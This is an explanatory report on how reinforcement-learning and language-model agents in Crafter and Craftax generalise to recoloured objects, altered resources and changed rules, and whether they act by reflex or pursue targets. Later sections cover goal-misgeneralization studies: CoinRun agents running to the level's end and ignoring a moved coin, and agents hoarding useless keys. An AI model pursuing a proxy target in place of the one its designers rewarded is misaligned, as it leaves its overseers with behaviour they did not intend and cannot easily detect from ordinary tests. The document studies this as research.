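Agents trained on normal Crafter do worse when familiar objects change colour or when the rules change, and agents trained in an easy version do worse in a harder one. Some altered games are harder for any agent, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop in performance. Comparing the agent with one trained in the altered game shows how much of the drop is due to unfamiliarity. In published results that allow this comparison, the share ranges from none to all.

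An agent can also fail in different ways. Suppose trees turn blue and an agent stops collecting wood. It may no longer recognise trees (a failure of *recognition*). It may recognise them but die on the way or search badly when they are scarce (a failure of *competence*). Or it may recognise trees and be able to reach them, but head for something else, such as whatever is still green (a failure of *target choice*). All three lower the same success rate. The rate can also be low without any failure, as when Craftax agents skip zombies because the dungeon gives more reward.

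### New colours

Stanić and colleagues published 15 altered versions of Crafter, called CrafterOOD. Some change how trees, cows, zombies, stone, coal and skeletons look but keep the rules the same. Each object comes in four colour variants, of which normal Crafter uses only one. The agents train for 1 million steps on a mixture of variants. The test version contains only the three variants that normal Crafter doesn't use, in equal shares.

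Each table entry gives the Crafter score on the training mixture, then on the test version, averaged over ten training runs. The LSTM agent is PPO with a memory network added. The self-attention agent, explained below, processes the image in patches.

| Share of each new variant in training | PPO | LSTM | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.2 / 9.2 | 10.7 / 11.0 | 9.7 / 9.7 |
| 16% | 9.9 / 10.0 | 11.5 / 11.4 | 9.6 / 10.6 |
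| 8% | 9.9 / 9.2 | 10.7 / 10.4 | 9.8 / 9.2 |
| 4% | 10.1 / 9.1 | 11.5 / 10.1 | 10.5 / 9.4 |
| 2% | 10.9 / 8.6 | 11.4 / 9.1 | 10.5 / 9.9 |
| 1% | 10.5 / 7.3 | 11.9 / 8.2 | 10.3 / 9.3 |
| 0% | 10.5 / 7.3 | 10.7 / 5.8 | 11.1 / 8.0 |

When each new variant made up at least 16% of the objects in training, the agents did about as well in the test as in training. When they had never seen the variants, PPO's score fell from 10.5 to 7.3 and the LSTM agent's from 10.7 to 5.8. In the top two rows, PPO had seen the new colours in training and scored 9.2 and 10.0 in the same test, so recolouring hardly makes the game harder for an agent that knows the colours. Most of PPO's fall to 7.3 therefore comes from unfamiliarity, and the agent most likely fails to recognise the recoloured objects.

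PPO still did much better than random play, which scores 1.6 in the normal game. Stanić and colleagues suggest that agents facing only new variants rely on chance or on things that look the same as before, such as water and iron. Unchanged objects can't explain a score of 7.3, though. Only five achievements involve no recoloured object: drinking, collecting a sapling, planting it, eating the ripe plant and waking up. (Iron looks the same, but mining it takes tools made of wood and stone.) An agent that always unlocked these five and never any of the others would score

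$$101^{5/22} - 1 \approx 1.9.$$

So the PPO agent must have used recoloured objects fairly often. It may have recognised some of them by shape. It may also have learned to hit whatever blocks its way, which collects wood even if it can't tell a tree from a rock.

A small amount of exposure raised the LSTM agent's test score from 5.8 to 8.2. Even 1% provides many examples, though. A normal map has about 189 trees, so nearly two of them would have each new colour. Over 5,000 maps, that makes more than 9,000 trees per colour, although the agent would come across only some of them. PPO and a PPO agent with a larger network each have the same averages at 1% as at 0%, so the published table may contain a copying error.

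*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends stating which part of a task changed and by how much, and limiting claims about robustness to the conditions tested. Here, those conditions are new colours for six kinds of object and agents trained for only 1 million steps. An agent trained for a billion steps might be more robust because it has learned more about the game, or less robust because it has had more practice with one set of colours.

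### More or fewer resources and enemies

The rest of CrafterOOD changes how many objects a map contains. A normal map averages 189 trees, 50 pieces of coal, 26 cows, 15 zombies and 9.5 skeletons. "Easy" versions have two or four times as many resources and correspondingly fewer enemies, and "hard" versions do the opposite. A "mixed" version has four times as many of everything. The easiest version has 764 trees and 3 zombies, while the hardest has 52 trees and 60 zombies.

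The entries again give the training score, followed by the test score.

| Training → test | PPO | LSTM | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ×2 → normal | 12.4 / 10.4 | 14.2 / 11.5 | 15.0 / 13.0 |
| Easy ×4 → normal | 13.1 / 8.8 | 15.1 / 9.1 | 18.6 / 12.8 |
| Mixed ×4 → normal | 13.4 / 9.2 | 13.0 / 9.0 | 15.5 / 10.6 |
| Normal → mixed ×4 | 10.2 / 11.2 | 10.7 / 11.6 | 11.3 / 12.6 |
| Normal → easy ×2 | 10.3 / 10.9 | 10.9 / 12.8 | 11.1 / 11.4 |
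| Normal → easy ×4 | 10.3 / 11.3 | 10.6 / 12.8 | 11.5 / 12.9 |
| Easy ×2 → hard ×2 | 11.7 / 8.0 | 13.7 / 7.6 | 15.4 / 10.5 |
| Easy ×4 → hard ×4 | 14.6 / 3.0 | 15.5 / 3.0 | 17.8 / 4.9 |

PPO's fall from 14.6 to 3.0 in the last row looks like a collapse, but an agent trained on the hardest maps might score badly there too. To allow for this, let $S(A, B)$ be the score of an agent trained in version $A$ and tested in version $B$. Then

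$$S(A,A) - S(A,B) = [S(A,A) - S(B,B)] + [S(B,B) - S(A,B)].$$

The first bracket measures how much harder $B$ is than $A$ for agents with the same amount of training. The second measures how much worse agents do in $B$ after training in $A$ instead of $B$.

The table allows this comparison when the test maps are normal. Stanić and colleagues report that PPO agents trained on normal maps score 10.3 on them, and self-attention agents 11.1. For training on the easiest maps, the loss divides as follows:

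$$\text{PPO: } 13.1 - 8.8 = 4.3 = 2.8 + 1.5$$

$$\text{Self-attention: } 18.6 - 12.8 = 5.8 = 7.5 - 1.7$$

About a third of PPO's loss comes from not having trained on normal maps. The self-attention agent lost more points than PPO, but it scored higher on normal maps than the same kind of agent trained on them. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.7 to 2.3 points for PPO's shortfall and 0.4 to 3.0 points for the self-attention agent's advantage.

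Training with only twice the resources helped more kinds of agent. PPO trained this way scored about the same as PPO trained on normal maps (10.4 against 10.3), and the LSTM agent scored higher than an LSTM agent trained on normal maps (11.5 against 10.4). When wood and coal are plentiful, agents probably complete the early steps more often and get more practice at the later ones. With four times the resources and only three zombies on the map, PPO may have had too little practice at searching and fighting.

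Stanić and colleagues didn't train any agents on the hard versions, so the fall to 3.0 can't be divided in the same way. All objects in these versions look normal, so the agents probably didn't fail to recognize them. That leaves the agents' competence and the difficulty of the maps as possible causes. With 60 zombies around and few cows to eat, even a good player would sometimes die early.

Agents can also score higher on new maps than on their training maps, yet still do worse than agents trained on the new ones. PPO agents trained on normal maps improved from 10.3 to 11.3 on the easiest maps, but PPO agents trained on the easiest maps scored 13.1 and 14.6 there in two separate experiments. The agents trained on normal maps benefited from the extra resources but didn't make full use of them.

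*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) raises the same problem of interpretation. Its agents control Aloy, the main character of the commercial game *Horizon Forbidden West*. They trained against one enemy at a time, drawn from 19 kinds. They also fought well against three kinds they had never met, including one that flies, although none of the 19 could fly. They won less often against two enemies at once. The paper attributes this to the fights being harder, but without agents trained against pairs for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the decline comes from inexperience.

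### How the self-attention agent works

Stanić and colleagues designed the self-attention agent to treat the image as a collection of objects. It processes each image in four stages:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features without shrinking it.
2. The agent cuts the grid into 64 patches and adds a code for each patch's position.
3. Two layers of *attention* combine the patches into a single summary vector.
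4. The policy chooses an action from that summary.

In an attention layer, the agent computes a query $q$ from the summary vector, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from each patch $i$. The weight of a patch depends on how well its key matches the query:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The new summary is $\sum_i w_i v_i$. (The summary vector also counts as one of the items in these sums.) When Stanić and colleagues plotted the weights, they found that the agent attended to a tree as it approached and then to the wood in its inventory. A distant zombie got little weight until it came closer.

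This design could help with new numbers of objects for two reasons. First, the agent applies the same calculation to every patch, so what it learns about a tree in one part of the view also applies elsewhere. The ordinary PPO network instead has separate weights for each position in the last layer before its policy. Second, the attention weights always add up to one, so extra trees change the summary less than they would change a plain sum. Stanić and colleagues didn't test either explanation. Each patch is 8 pixels wide while a map cell is about 7, so patches don't match objects exactly.

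The results give some reason to doubt that the agent transfers better than PPO. When moved from the easiest maps to normal ones, the agent kept 69% of its training score and PPO kept 67%. From easy to hard maps at the ×2 level, both kept 68%. The agent kept clearly more only in the most extreme test, 28% against 21%. Most of its lead in the tests therefore comes from having learned more on the resource-rich maps.

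Attention alone isn't enough, either. A related agent uses *cross-attention*, in which eight learned queries each gather information from the patches, and the policy receives the average of the results. Its mean test score over the eight pairs of versions was 8.9, slightly below PPO's 9.1, while the self-attention agent averaged 11.1. All three agents used settings tuned for PPO, which may have lowered both attention agents' scores.

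The self-attention agent lost 3.1 points when objects had colours never seen in training, and PPO lost 3.2, so the self-attention agent doesn't seem to recognise entirely new colours any better than PPO. Its advantage was clearest when each new colour appeared on 1% of the training objects, which suggests that it learns more from rare examples.

### Changing the rules

Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, went further and altered what objects do. Their worlds are versions of Crafter with three kinds of change:

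- *Terrain:* trees may grow next to sand, and lava may be safe to walk on.
- *Survival:* cows may shoot arrows, and eating a zombie may restore health.
- *Task dependencies:* hitting stone may yield a diamond, and a table may cost diamonds instead of wood.

The 22 achievements stay the same. A program checks that each one is still possible and that the map contains enough materials for it. Tang and colleagues chose seven altered worlds, covering each kind of change alone and in every combination.

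They trained a separate DreamerV3 agent for 1 million steps in each world. They also took an agent trained in normal Crafter and tested it in all seven, a comparison that CrafterOOD lacks for its hard maps. The table gives the average reward per episode.

| World | Trained in that world | Trained in normal Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Crafter | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Survival | 8.6 | 6.4 |
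| Task dependencies | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Terrain and tasks | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Survival and tasks | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| All three | 5.1 | 1.2 |

The agent trained in normal Crafter averaged 3.6 across the seven altered worlds, 7.9 points lower than in normal Crafter. Agents trained in the altered worlds averaged 7.9 there, so about 3.6 points of the loss come from those worlds being harder to learn and 4.2 from the first agent having learned different rules. Having learned different rules accounts for 7.4 of the 9.3 points lost in the world with new survival and task rules, but only 2.2 points in the survival world, where results vary so much between episodes that this 2.2-point difference could be chance.

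With new task rules, an agent can recognise every object and still fail, because hitting a tree no longer gives what it used to. This is a failure of competence because the agent's knowledge of how to get things is out of date. No agent could know the new rules in advance, so a fair test measures how quickly it learns them. Skilled Crafter players earned between 16 and 18 points in these worlds after five episodes of practice. The transferred DreamerV3 agent received no further training, so it could adapt only through its memory within an episode. The rules had never changed during its training, so it had no reason to learn to check them.

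(Tang and colleagues also trained PPO in each world, but with a software library's default settings. It earned only 1.9 points in normal Crafter, so its low scores in the altered worlds reveal little.)

### Learning new rules during play

Tang and colleagues were mainly interested in agents built on language models, which might work out new rules without retraining. They used GPT-4 and had a program describe the screen to it in words, such as "tree is in front of me". This largely rules out failures to recognize what was on the screen. An agent that reasoned in writing before it acted earned 7.7 points in normal Crafter and 1.5 in the world with new survival and task rules.

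Tang and colleagues then told the agent the rules. Its reward in the altered world rose to 4.9, compared with 7.9 in normal Crafter when given that game's rules. Not knowing the rules explains about half of the original gap. The rest could come from the difficulty of the world or from trouble acting on rules that contradict common sense. They saw a good deal of such trouble. For example, one model hit a diamond block, received coal, and recorded that diamond blocks give diamonds.

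Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, built an agent that corrects this kind of mistake explicitly. It works in a loop:

1. A language model proposes an action and predicts whether it will succeed.
2. The agent compares earlier predictions with what really happened, and the language model writes rules to explain the differences.
3. The agent converts the rules into code and keeps a small set that corrects as many wrong predictions as possible.
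4. These rules override the language model's later predictions. If they predict that an action will fail, the agent revises its plan.

WALL-E 2.0 keeps a record of where it has seen things. After about 5,600 steps of experience per world, it averaged 6.7 points in the seven altered worlds, compared with 5.5 for Tang and colleagues' best language-model agent. DreamerV3 averaged 7.9, but after a million steps in each world. WALL-E 2.0 did better than in normal Crafter when only the terrain or only the survival rules changed, but it earned only 1.3 points when all three kinds of change were combined. Zhou and colleagues think the agent's rules are too specific to capture several interacting changes.

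WALL-E 2.0 predicts the outcome of an action before taking it and changes its plan when the predicted outcome is bad, so it meets much of the definition of target pursuit by design. We can infer little from this about agents like PPO, which have no such step built in.

Newer language models still struggle with altered rules, at least in other games. *SciGame* (2026) tests whether models can discover the real or invented laws of simulated worlds. On one group of invented laws involving time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 9.7% of episodes with four fixed observations and 16.7% in an adaptive setting. GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate fell from 8.3% to 1.4% between the same two settings. The paper suggests that familiar knowledge keeps models from accepting relations that contradict it.

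Prior knowledge can also prevent an agent from finding evidence that the rules have changed. In one Mars world, hitting a diamond block with bare hands gives coal, but GPT-4 rarely discovered this because it assumed it needed an iron pickaxe and didn't try. Agents without language show the same pattern. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) changed the rules of small grid games after 50,000 episodes and let the agents keep learning. When lava became harmful, DreamerV2 adapted faster than PPO, which never fully recovered. But when lava became harmless, which opened a shortcut, DreamerV2 failed to adapt. An agent that has learned to avoid lava has little chance of discovering that it is safe, and its usual route still works.

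### Testing for target choice

None of these experiments isolates target choice, because they report overall scores. An agent can score low because it heads for the wrong thing, can't see the right thing, or can't reach it. Testing each possibility separately requires small, controlled scenes. *One Life to Learn* (2025) provides more than 40 such scenes for a version of Crafter, many of them in pairs. For example, in one scene the player has enough wood to make a pickaxe, and in its partner something required is missing. The paper uses the scenes to check whether learned models of the game predict the right outcome, but similar scenes could test policies.

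To test recognition, researchers could place an agent beside a single blue tree and see whether the agent chops it as readily as a green one. To test competence, they could keep the normal colours and vary how far away the tree is or how many zombies are in the way. To test target choice, they could put two objects within easy reach, such as a blue tree and a green rock, after the agent has shown it can use each one alone. If it needs wood and still walks to the rock, it has probably learned to approach green things. *CrafterDojo* notes that Crafter's open code makes it easy to change maps, items and rules.

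Rule changes can make this test more precise. If hitting stone now yields diamonds, an agent that pursues diamonds and one that has learned to approach white gems would both begin by looking for the gems, since neither has encountered the new rule. Their behavior should differ only after they have hit stone and received a diamond. Normally, an agent would have no reason to get a second diamond, because the game rewards only the first. In one of the Mars worlds, however, a table requires two. If an agent there had just got its first diamond from stone, its next few moves would show whether it had connected stone with the diamond it still needed.

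## Could reflexes alone produce these results?

Reflexes alone could produce most of the results so far. Success on new maps rules out memorised routes, but a policy that only reacts to what is on the screen can also succeed, because objects look and behave the same on every map. To tell reflexes from target pursuit, researchers need situations in which the two lead to different actions.

### The two hypotheses

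Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses what to do by predicting whether this will lead to certain favoured outcomes. In Crafter, a policy with the target $g$ (say, a diamond in the inventory) would choose

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \Pr(g \mid h_t, a),$$

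where $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed so far. A purely reactive policy computes

$$a_t = f(o_t)$$

from the current observation $o_t$ alone, without estimating what the action will bring about.

PlaNet plans explicitly, using separate learned models of how the world responds to actions and how much reward follows. At every step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and refines them towards the best. A PPO policy has no separate components for modelling or planning, but Ngo and colleagues argue that a single network could learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. They say it is an open question how far existing agents do this.

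Scores can't show whether an agent plans or only reacts, because a large enough table of reactions could copy a planner's choices in every situation that comes up in training. The two explanations differ in how the policy arrives at an action, and they predict different behaviour only where training hasn't already determined what to do.

An agent can go beyond reflexes without comparing the outcomes of different actions. For example, it might remember where it saw water, or stick to one task until it is finished. Some researchers also use "goal" more loosely. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not the agent represents that task internally. A good reflex policy has goals in this sense too.

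### Seven rules for a wood pickaxe

The following policy collects wood, places a table and makes a wood pickaxe. It uses only the visible cells and the inventory, and at each step it follows the first rule that applies. A "free" cell is grass, sand or path with nothing on it.

1. If the inventory contains a wood pickaxe, stop. (Rules for collecting stone would go here.)
2. If the inventory contains wood and a table is within one cell, make a wood pickaxe.
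3. If the inventory contains at least three wood and the cell in front is free, place a table.
4. If the inventory contains at least three wood, step onto any free neighbouring cell.
5. If a tree is directly in front, use "do".
6. If a tree is in view, move towards the nearest one, or in a random direction if something else is in the way.
7. Otherwise, keep walking in the direction the player faces, and turn at random when the next cell isn't free.

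Three wood is just enough for the table and the pickaxe. Rule 4 is needed because a player who has just chopped a tree is still facing it, and a table can only be placed on a free cell. Rule 7 needs no memory, since the picture shows which way the player faces.

None of these rules depends on the seed, which affects only how often and in what order they apply. Finding a tree is rarely difficult. Trees fill about 4.6% of a normal map's cells, and every step east or west brings seven new cells into view. Twenty steps in one direction would reveal about six trees if they were spread evenly. Trees grow in clusters, so some searches take longer, but the player has about 350 steps before thirst kills it.

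The policy should therefore work on almost any map, and it would look purposeful. Stanić and colleagues describe a trained agent that collects two pieces of wood, attends to the wood in its inventory, builds a table, and then fetches more wood for a sword and a pickaxe. They compare this sequence to what a human player would do. The seven rules produce a similar sequence, and rule 3 would also require attending to the wood.

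The policy does badly when a long lake lies between the player and the nearest tree. Rule 6 keeps moving the player towards the shore, and random sidesteps are enough to get around a pond but not anything much larger.

### How far can written rules go?

Rules of this type can do much more than obtain a pickaxe. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026), coding agents (language models that write and test programs) developed a policy for full Craftax that contains no neural network and calls no language model during play. On 2,048 new maps, it reached the last of the nine floors in 50.49% of episodes. A later version reached that floor equally often and defeated the final boss in 28.37% of episodes. The PPO agents of Matthews and colleagues almost never got below the first dungeon.

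When the coding agents rewrote the later version as a rule program, it had 149 rules in order of priority, with survival and combat at the top. As in the pickaxe policy, the first rule that matches determines the action. (The comparison with PPO isn't an even one, because the coding agents could read the game's source code and restart play from saved positions.)

But Gallego's program has more than reflexes. It keeps a map of each floor it has visited and estimates things it can't see, such as how soon an enemy can strike again. It also has internal goals that persist over many steps, each with conditions for starting, finishing and giving up. While exploring the ice floor, for example, it can go back up to the fire floor for food and then resume exploring. This is a good deal closer to target pursuit than the seven rules are, but the program keeps heading for the last floor unless someone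 compiles a different task into it.

The coding agents did much of the looking ahead while developing the program. They had to judge changes by whether the rest of the journey succeeded, not just the next step. Gallego illustrates why with a hypothetical pair of detours. One succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the player so weak that it then has a 20% chance of completing the journey, for an overall chance of $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. The other succeeds 80% of the time but leaves the player well supplied, with a 50% chance of completing the journey, for an overall chance of $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$. A rule that favours the second detour can be very simple, and the program doesn't have to repeat the calculation when it plays. PPO training also adjusts the policy according to the results of its actions, so the policy can take account of consequences without predicting them.

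### Where reflexes and target pursuit lead to different actions

| Situation | Reflexes | Target pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Something blocks the usual route | Repeat the usual move, or move at random | Find or make another way |
| A needed resource is out of view | Search as if the agent had never seen it | Go back to where it was |
| A familiar target has lost its use | Keep collecting it | Leave it alone |
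| The usual cue no longer leads to the reward | Follow the cue | Follow whatever leads to the reward |

**Blocked routes.** Hafner saw DreamerV2 build bridges across lakes, which looks like making a new route when one is blocked, but this may need little foresight. According to the game rules in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), a stone placed on water becomes a solid block, which the player has to mine before walking there. Three reflexes are enough to do this: place a stone when facing water, mine when facing stone, and walk when the way is open. Placing and collecting stone each earn a point in every episode, so an agent has reason to learn these actions even if it never needs a bridge. An agent that built bridges when something it needed was on the far side, and not otherwise, would be stronger evidence of foresight.

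Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order it wasn't given at the start, alongside a bot that visited them in the right order. When they substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, even though its observations included the reward. The agent had never needed an alternative in training, because following the bot had always worked.

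Suppose an agent passes a diamond before it has the iron pickaxe needed to mine it, then makes the pickaxe somewhere the diamond is out of view. Researchers could compare how long the agent takes to reach the diamond with how long it takes when it has never seen the diamond. A faster return would show that the agent had remembered the location of a diamond it couldn't yet mine. But an agent without memory would fail this test even if it planned perfectly with everything on the screen, so failure wouldn't show that the agent acts by reflex.

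Agents can keep pursuing a target after it has lost its use. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and shields protect it from the monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they stopped collecting shields once the monsters were gone. Something similar could happen in Crafter with anything that becomes useless only late in an episode, because weaker agents rarely get that far in training.

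In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tried a related change in Crafter itself. Their system, NEXUS, trains a separate network for each skill, such as finding water, and chooses among the skills using written rules, another network or a mixture of both. When they removed the need to drink after training, all three versions of NEXUS did as well as before or better. Ordinary agents either got worse or had scored low to begin with, across Crafter and two Atari games that they simplified in similar ways.

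Emunds and colleagues credit the rules, which switch off skills that the agent no longer needs. But in Crafter, the version without rules held up too, so the rules can't fully explain the result there. The test also doesn't distinguish reflexes from target pursuit, because an agent whose reflex is to look for water when its drink level is low will stop looking if the level stays full.

A second table might make a better test, because it earns no reward and is useful only for making more tools. Researchers could give the player every tool and plenty of wood, let it place its first table, and then move the player out of sight of it. An agent that places a table whenever it has wood and sees no table would build another, while an agent that builds tables in order to make tools would not.

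### What agents can do without memory

Agents without memory show roughly how much a policy can achieve by responding only to what it currently observes. Stanić and colleagues trained a PPO agent with a large feedforward network, which carries nothing over from one step to the next. After 1 million training steps, it unlocked 19 of the 22 achievements at least occasionally, and after 20 million it unlocked 21.

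The game displays much of what an agent would otherwise need to remember. An agent that has made a stone pickaxe doesn't need to remember the steps behind it, because the pickaxe appears in the inventory and the agent can follow a rule such as "with a stone pickaxe, mine iron". Stanić and colleagues call the inventory display a "scratchpad". The agent changes it by acting and reads it at the next step. Tunnels and tables also show some of what the agent has done, but only while they are in view. The screen keeps no lasting record of where the agent has already searched or whether it has defeated a zombie.

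Stanić and colleagues removed the display to test how much agents rely on it. The table gives the Crafter scores of agents with the smaller network, averaged over ten training runs.

| Agent | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no memory | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| PPO with LSTM memory | 10.4 | 7.7 |

Memory made no difference when the agent had the display, and added 0.8 points when it didn't (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 1.2). The LSTM apparently kept track of some of the missing information, but not most of it. The display also shows the player's health, food, drink and energy, so part of the loss from removing it may come from not knowing when to drink rather than from losing track of tools and materials.

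PPO scored far above random play's 1.6 even without memory or a display. One possible reason is that a failed attempt uses up only one step, so an agent standing by a table can keep trying to make a pickaxe without knowing how much wood it has.

With the larger network and the display, the agent with memory scored 12.1 and the one without memory scored 11.6. Stanić and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from remembering the map, but a difference this small could be chance. The evidence is clearer in full Craftax, where Matthews and colleagues found that PPO with memory entered the dungeon significantly more often than PPO without it, which gave it access to the larger rewards underground. They didn't test what the agent remembers, which could be the location of a staircase or just the direction it has been walking.

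Using memory is not the same as planning, and an agent can do either without the other. A chess player who sees a position for the first time can plan without knowing the earlier moves, because the board shows everything that matters. A feedforward network could likewise plan within the visible part of a Crafter map. To find a way around a lake, for example, it could compute each cell's distance $d(c)$ from the nearest tree. It would start with 0 at the trees and infinity elsewhere, and then repeat

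$$d_{k+1}(c) = \min\Big(d_k(c),\; 1 + \min_{c'} d_k(c')\Big),$$

where $c'$ runs over the neighbouring cells that the player can walk on, plus any neighbouring tree. After $k$ rounds, the distances are right for every cell within $k$ steps of a tree. The player then moves to whichever neighbouring cell has the lowest value.

If each layer of the network performed one round of planning, a ten-step detour would take ten layers. The networks that Matthews and colleagues used have four layers, so they have little room to plan in exactly this way, although a layer might combine or approximate several rounds. Ngo and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Guez and others as evidence that planning can emerge in networks not designed for it, and that it can work on harder problems than those in training.

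### The moved coin

The best-known case of agents following a cue after it stopped predicting reward comes from CoinRun, the platform game whose agents had generalised well to new maps. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents without memory on a version in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the episode, and nothing else earned reward. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

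An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Agents that could see the coin missed it somewhat less often, so the coin influenced them, but not much.

The agents might have been heading for the wall instead of simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the player pass through the wall. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached it, the agent kept going. (The critic, on the other hand, predicted the most reward just before the wall, so the two networks had learned different things.)

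Ordinary held-out maps could never have exposed the problem. Let $G_1(\pi, m)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ on map $m$ when the game rewards touching the coin, and $G_2(\pi, m)$ the return when it rewards reaching the right-hand end. If the coin is at that end on every map the generator can produce, the two are equal for every policy, and so are their averages:

$$J_1(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q}[G_1(\pi, m)] = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q}[G_2(\pi, m)] = J_2(\pi).$$

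When the two targets coincide on every map, testing on a million new seeds would give the same result as testing on ten. Training on such maps rewards both targets equally, so the agent learns whichever is easier for its network. Only maps on which the targets differ can help. When the coin was in a random place on just 2% of the training maps, the agents went for it far more often, and raising that share increased the effect.

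Is running to the right a reflex, or does the agent pursue the wrong target? Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains capable but appears to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the game:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

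The first averages over the reward functions $R$ that the agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over possible fixed policies $d$, where $\eta$ gives the prior probability of each $R$ or $d$. If the first is larger, the path looks goal-directed.

They computed both in a small grid world. A policy that still went to the goal's training location after the goal had moved was goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games, and they didn't do it for CoinRun. It is also based only on behaviour, so the seven pickaxe rules would probably count as goal-directed, since they take the player fairly directly to the nearest tree. The CoinRun agents clearly weren't pursuing the coin, but they may have been pursuing the right-hand end of the level,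 or they may simply have had a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles.

### What always coincides in Crafter?

Crafter resembles the version of CoinRun with randomly placed coins, because trees and ores can lie in any direction from the starting point. An agent that always went right instead of seeking a target would often find nothing. Other features do occur together on every map, because the generator and the rules never separate them.

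| Target | What always goes with it | A test that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | The green texture of a tree, with grassland nearby | A tree of another colour, or one inside a cave |
| Diamond | A white gem in a mountain | A diamond in open grass |
| Skeleton | A dark tunnel | A skeleton in a meadow |
| Reward for a tool or diamond | Its symbol in the inventory | A player who starts with the item |

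The last row covers seven achievements. Tools and diamonds stay in the inventory, so in a normal episode, an agent that has one has already received the reward for getting it. If the player started with a diamond, mining another would still earn a point. An agent that stopped looking for diamonds in that case would have learned either to react to the diamond symbol in the inventory or to pursue having a diamond rather than the reward for collecting one.

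Langosco and colleagues' other experiments suggest which coincidences agents pick up. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. The blue tree and green rock proposed earlier would give a Crafter agent the same choice between colour and shape.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the numbers, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory display. Wood and stone in Crafter are like these keys because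 they are mainly useful for getting other things. Crafter also gives a point for the first piece of each, which makes it even harder to tell whether an agent collects them to get other things or for their own sake.

### Does variety favour searching for targets?

A serious argument against reflexes alone builds on Hafner's point that memorised routes fail on new maps. Each episode has a new map, so an agent relying on routines would need more of them as the number of possible layouts grows, while one general procedure for finding a way to a target would cover every layout. A network has limited capacity, so training should favour the general procedure. Ngo and colleagues add that planning is often an efficient way to use limited data, and that people rely on it especially when later steps depend on much earlier ones, as they do in collecting a diamond.

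It is true that no agent can learn a separate response to every possible view. The view contains 62 cells besides the player's own, so even if each cell were only open or blocked, there would be about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ possible views. But the seven rules, which are much simpler than a planner, also give an answer for every possible view, so variety doesn't put them at a disadvantage as it does a long list of routes.

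A planner has an advantage on maps where the simple rules leave the player stuck, such as behind a long lake. If that happens on one map in twenty and the player misses one achievement each time, the average score drops by 0.05 points out of 22. The drop is much larger if the player can't get any wood, because the whole tool chain depends on it. At that rate, an agent that trains on a million maps will have been stuck on 50,000 of them, and in CoinRun an even smaller share of unusual maps was enough to change what agents pursued. Long training therefore probably teaches agents to get around obstacles. They could search for a route, or they could add an eighth rule that follows the shore until the way is clear, and either method would get the player to the tree on most maps.

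## What do the trained networks represent about achievements and consequences?

A policy that searches for a way round a lake and a policy with an eighth rule can lead the player to the same tree, but their networks have to compute different things. Several researchers have looked inside trained networks for this kind of difference. In Crafter, the features that a PPO agent computes contain some information about which achievement comes next, and the critic's predictions reflect several of the game's rules. Neither result shows that a policy picks actions by predicting their outcomes. The strongest evidence that an agent can do this without a separate model of its game comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A researcher who tried a similar analysis on a Craftax agent found no internal target that they could change.

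### Predicting the next achievement

Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, trained a PPO agent without memory for 1 million steps of Crafter. A larger network and some normalisation had already raised its Crafter score from 8.2 to 15.6. To find out whether it had learned how achievements follow one another, they used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal features as its input:

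1. They trained a separate expert agent and recorded 215,578 images from its episodes.
2. They ran 50,000 of these images through the PPO agent's encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of 1,024 features.
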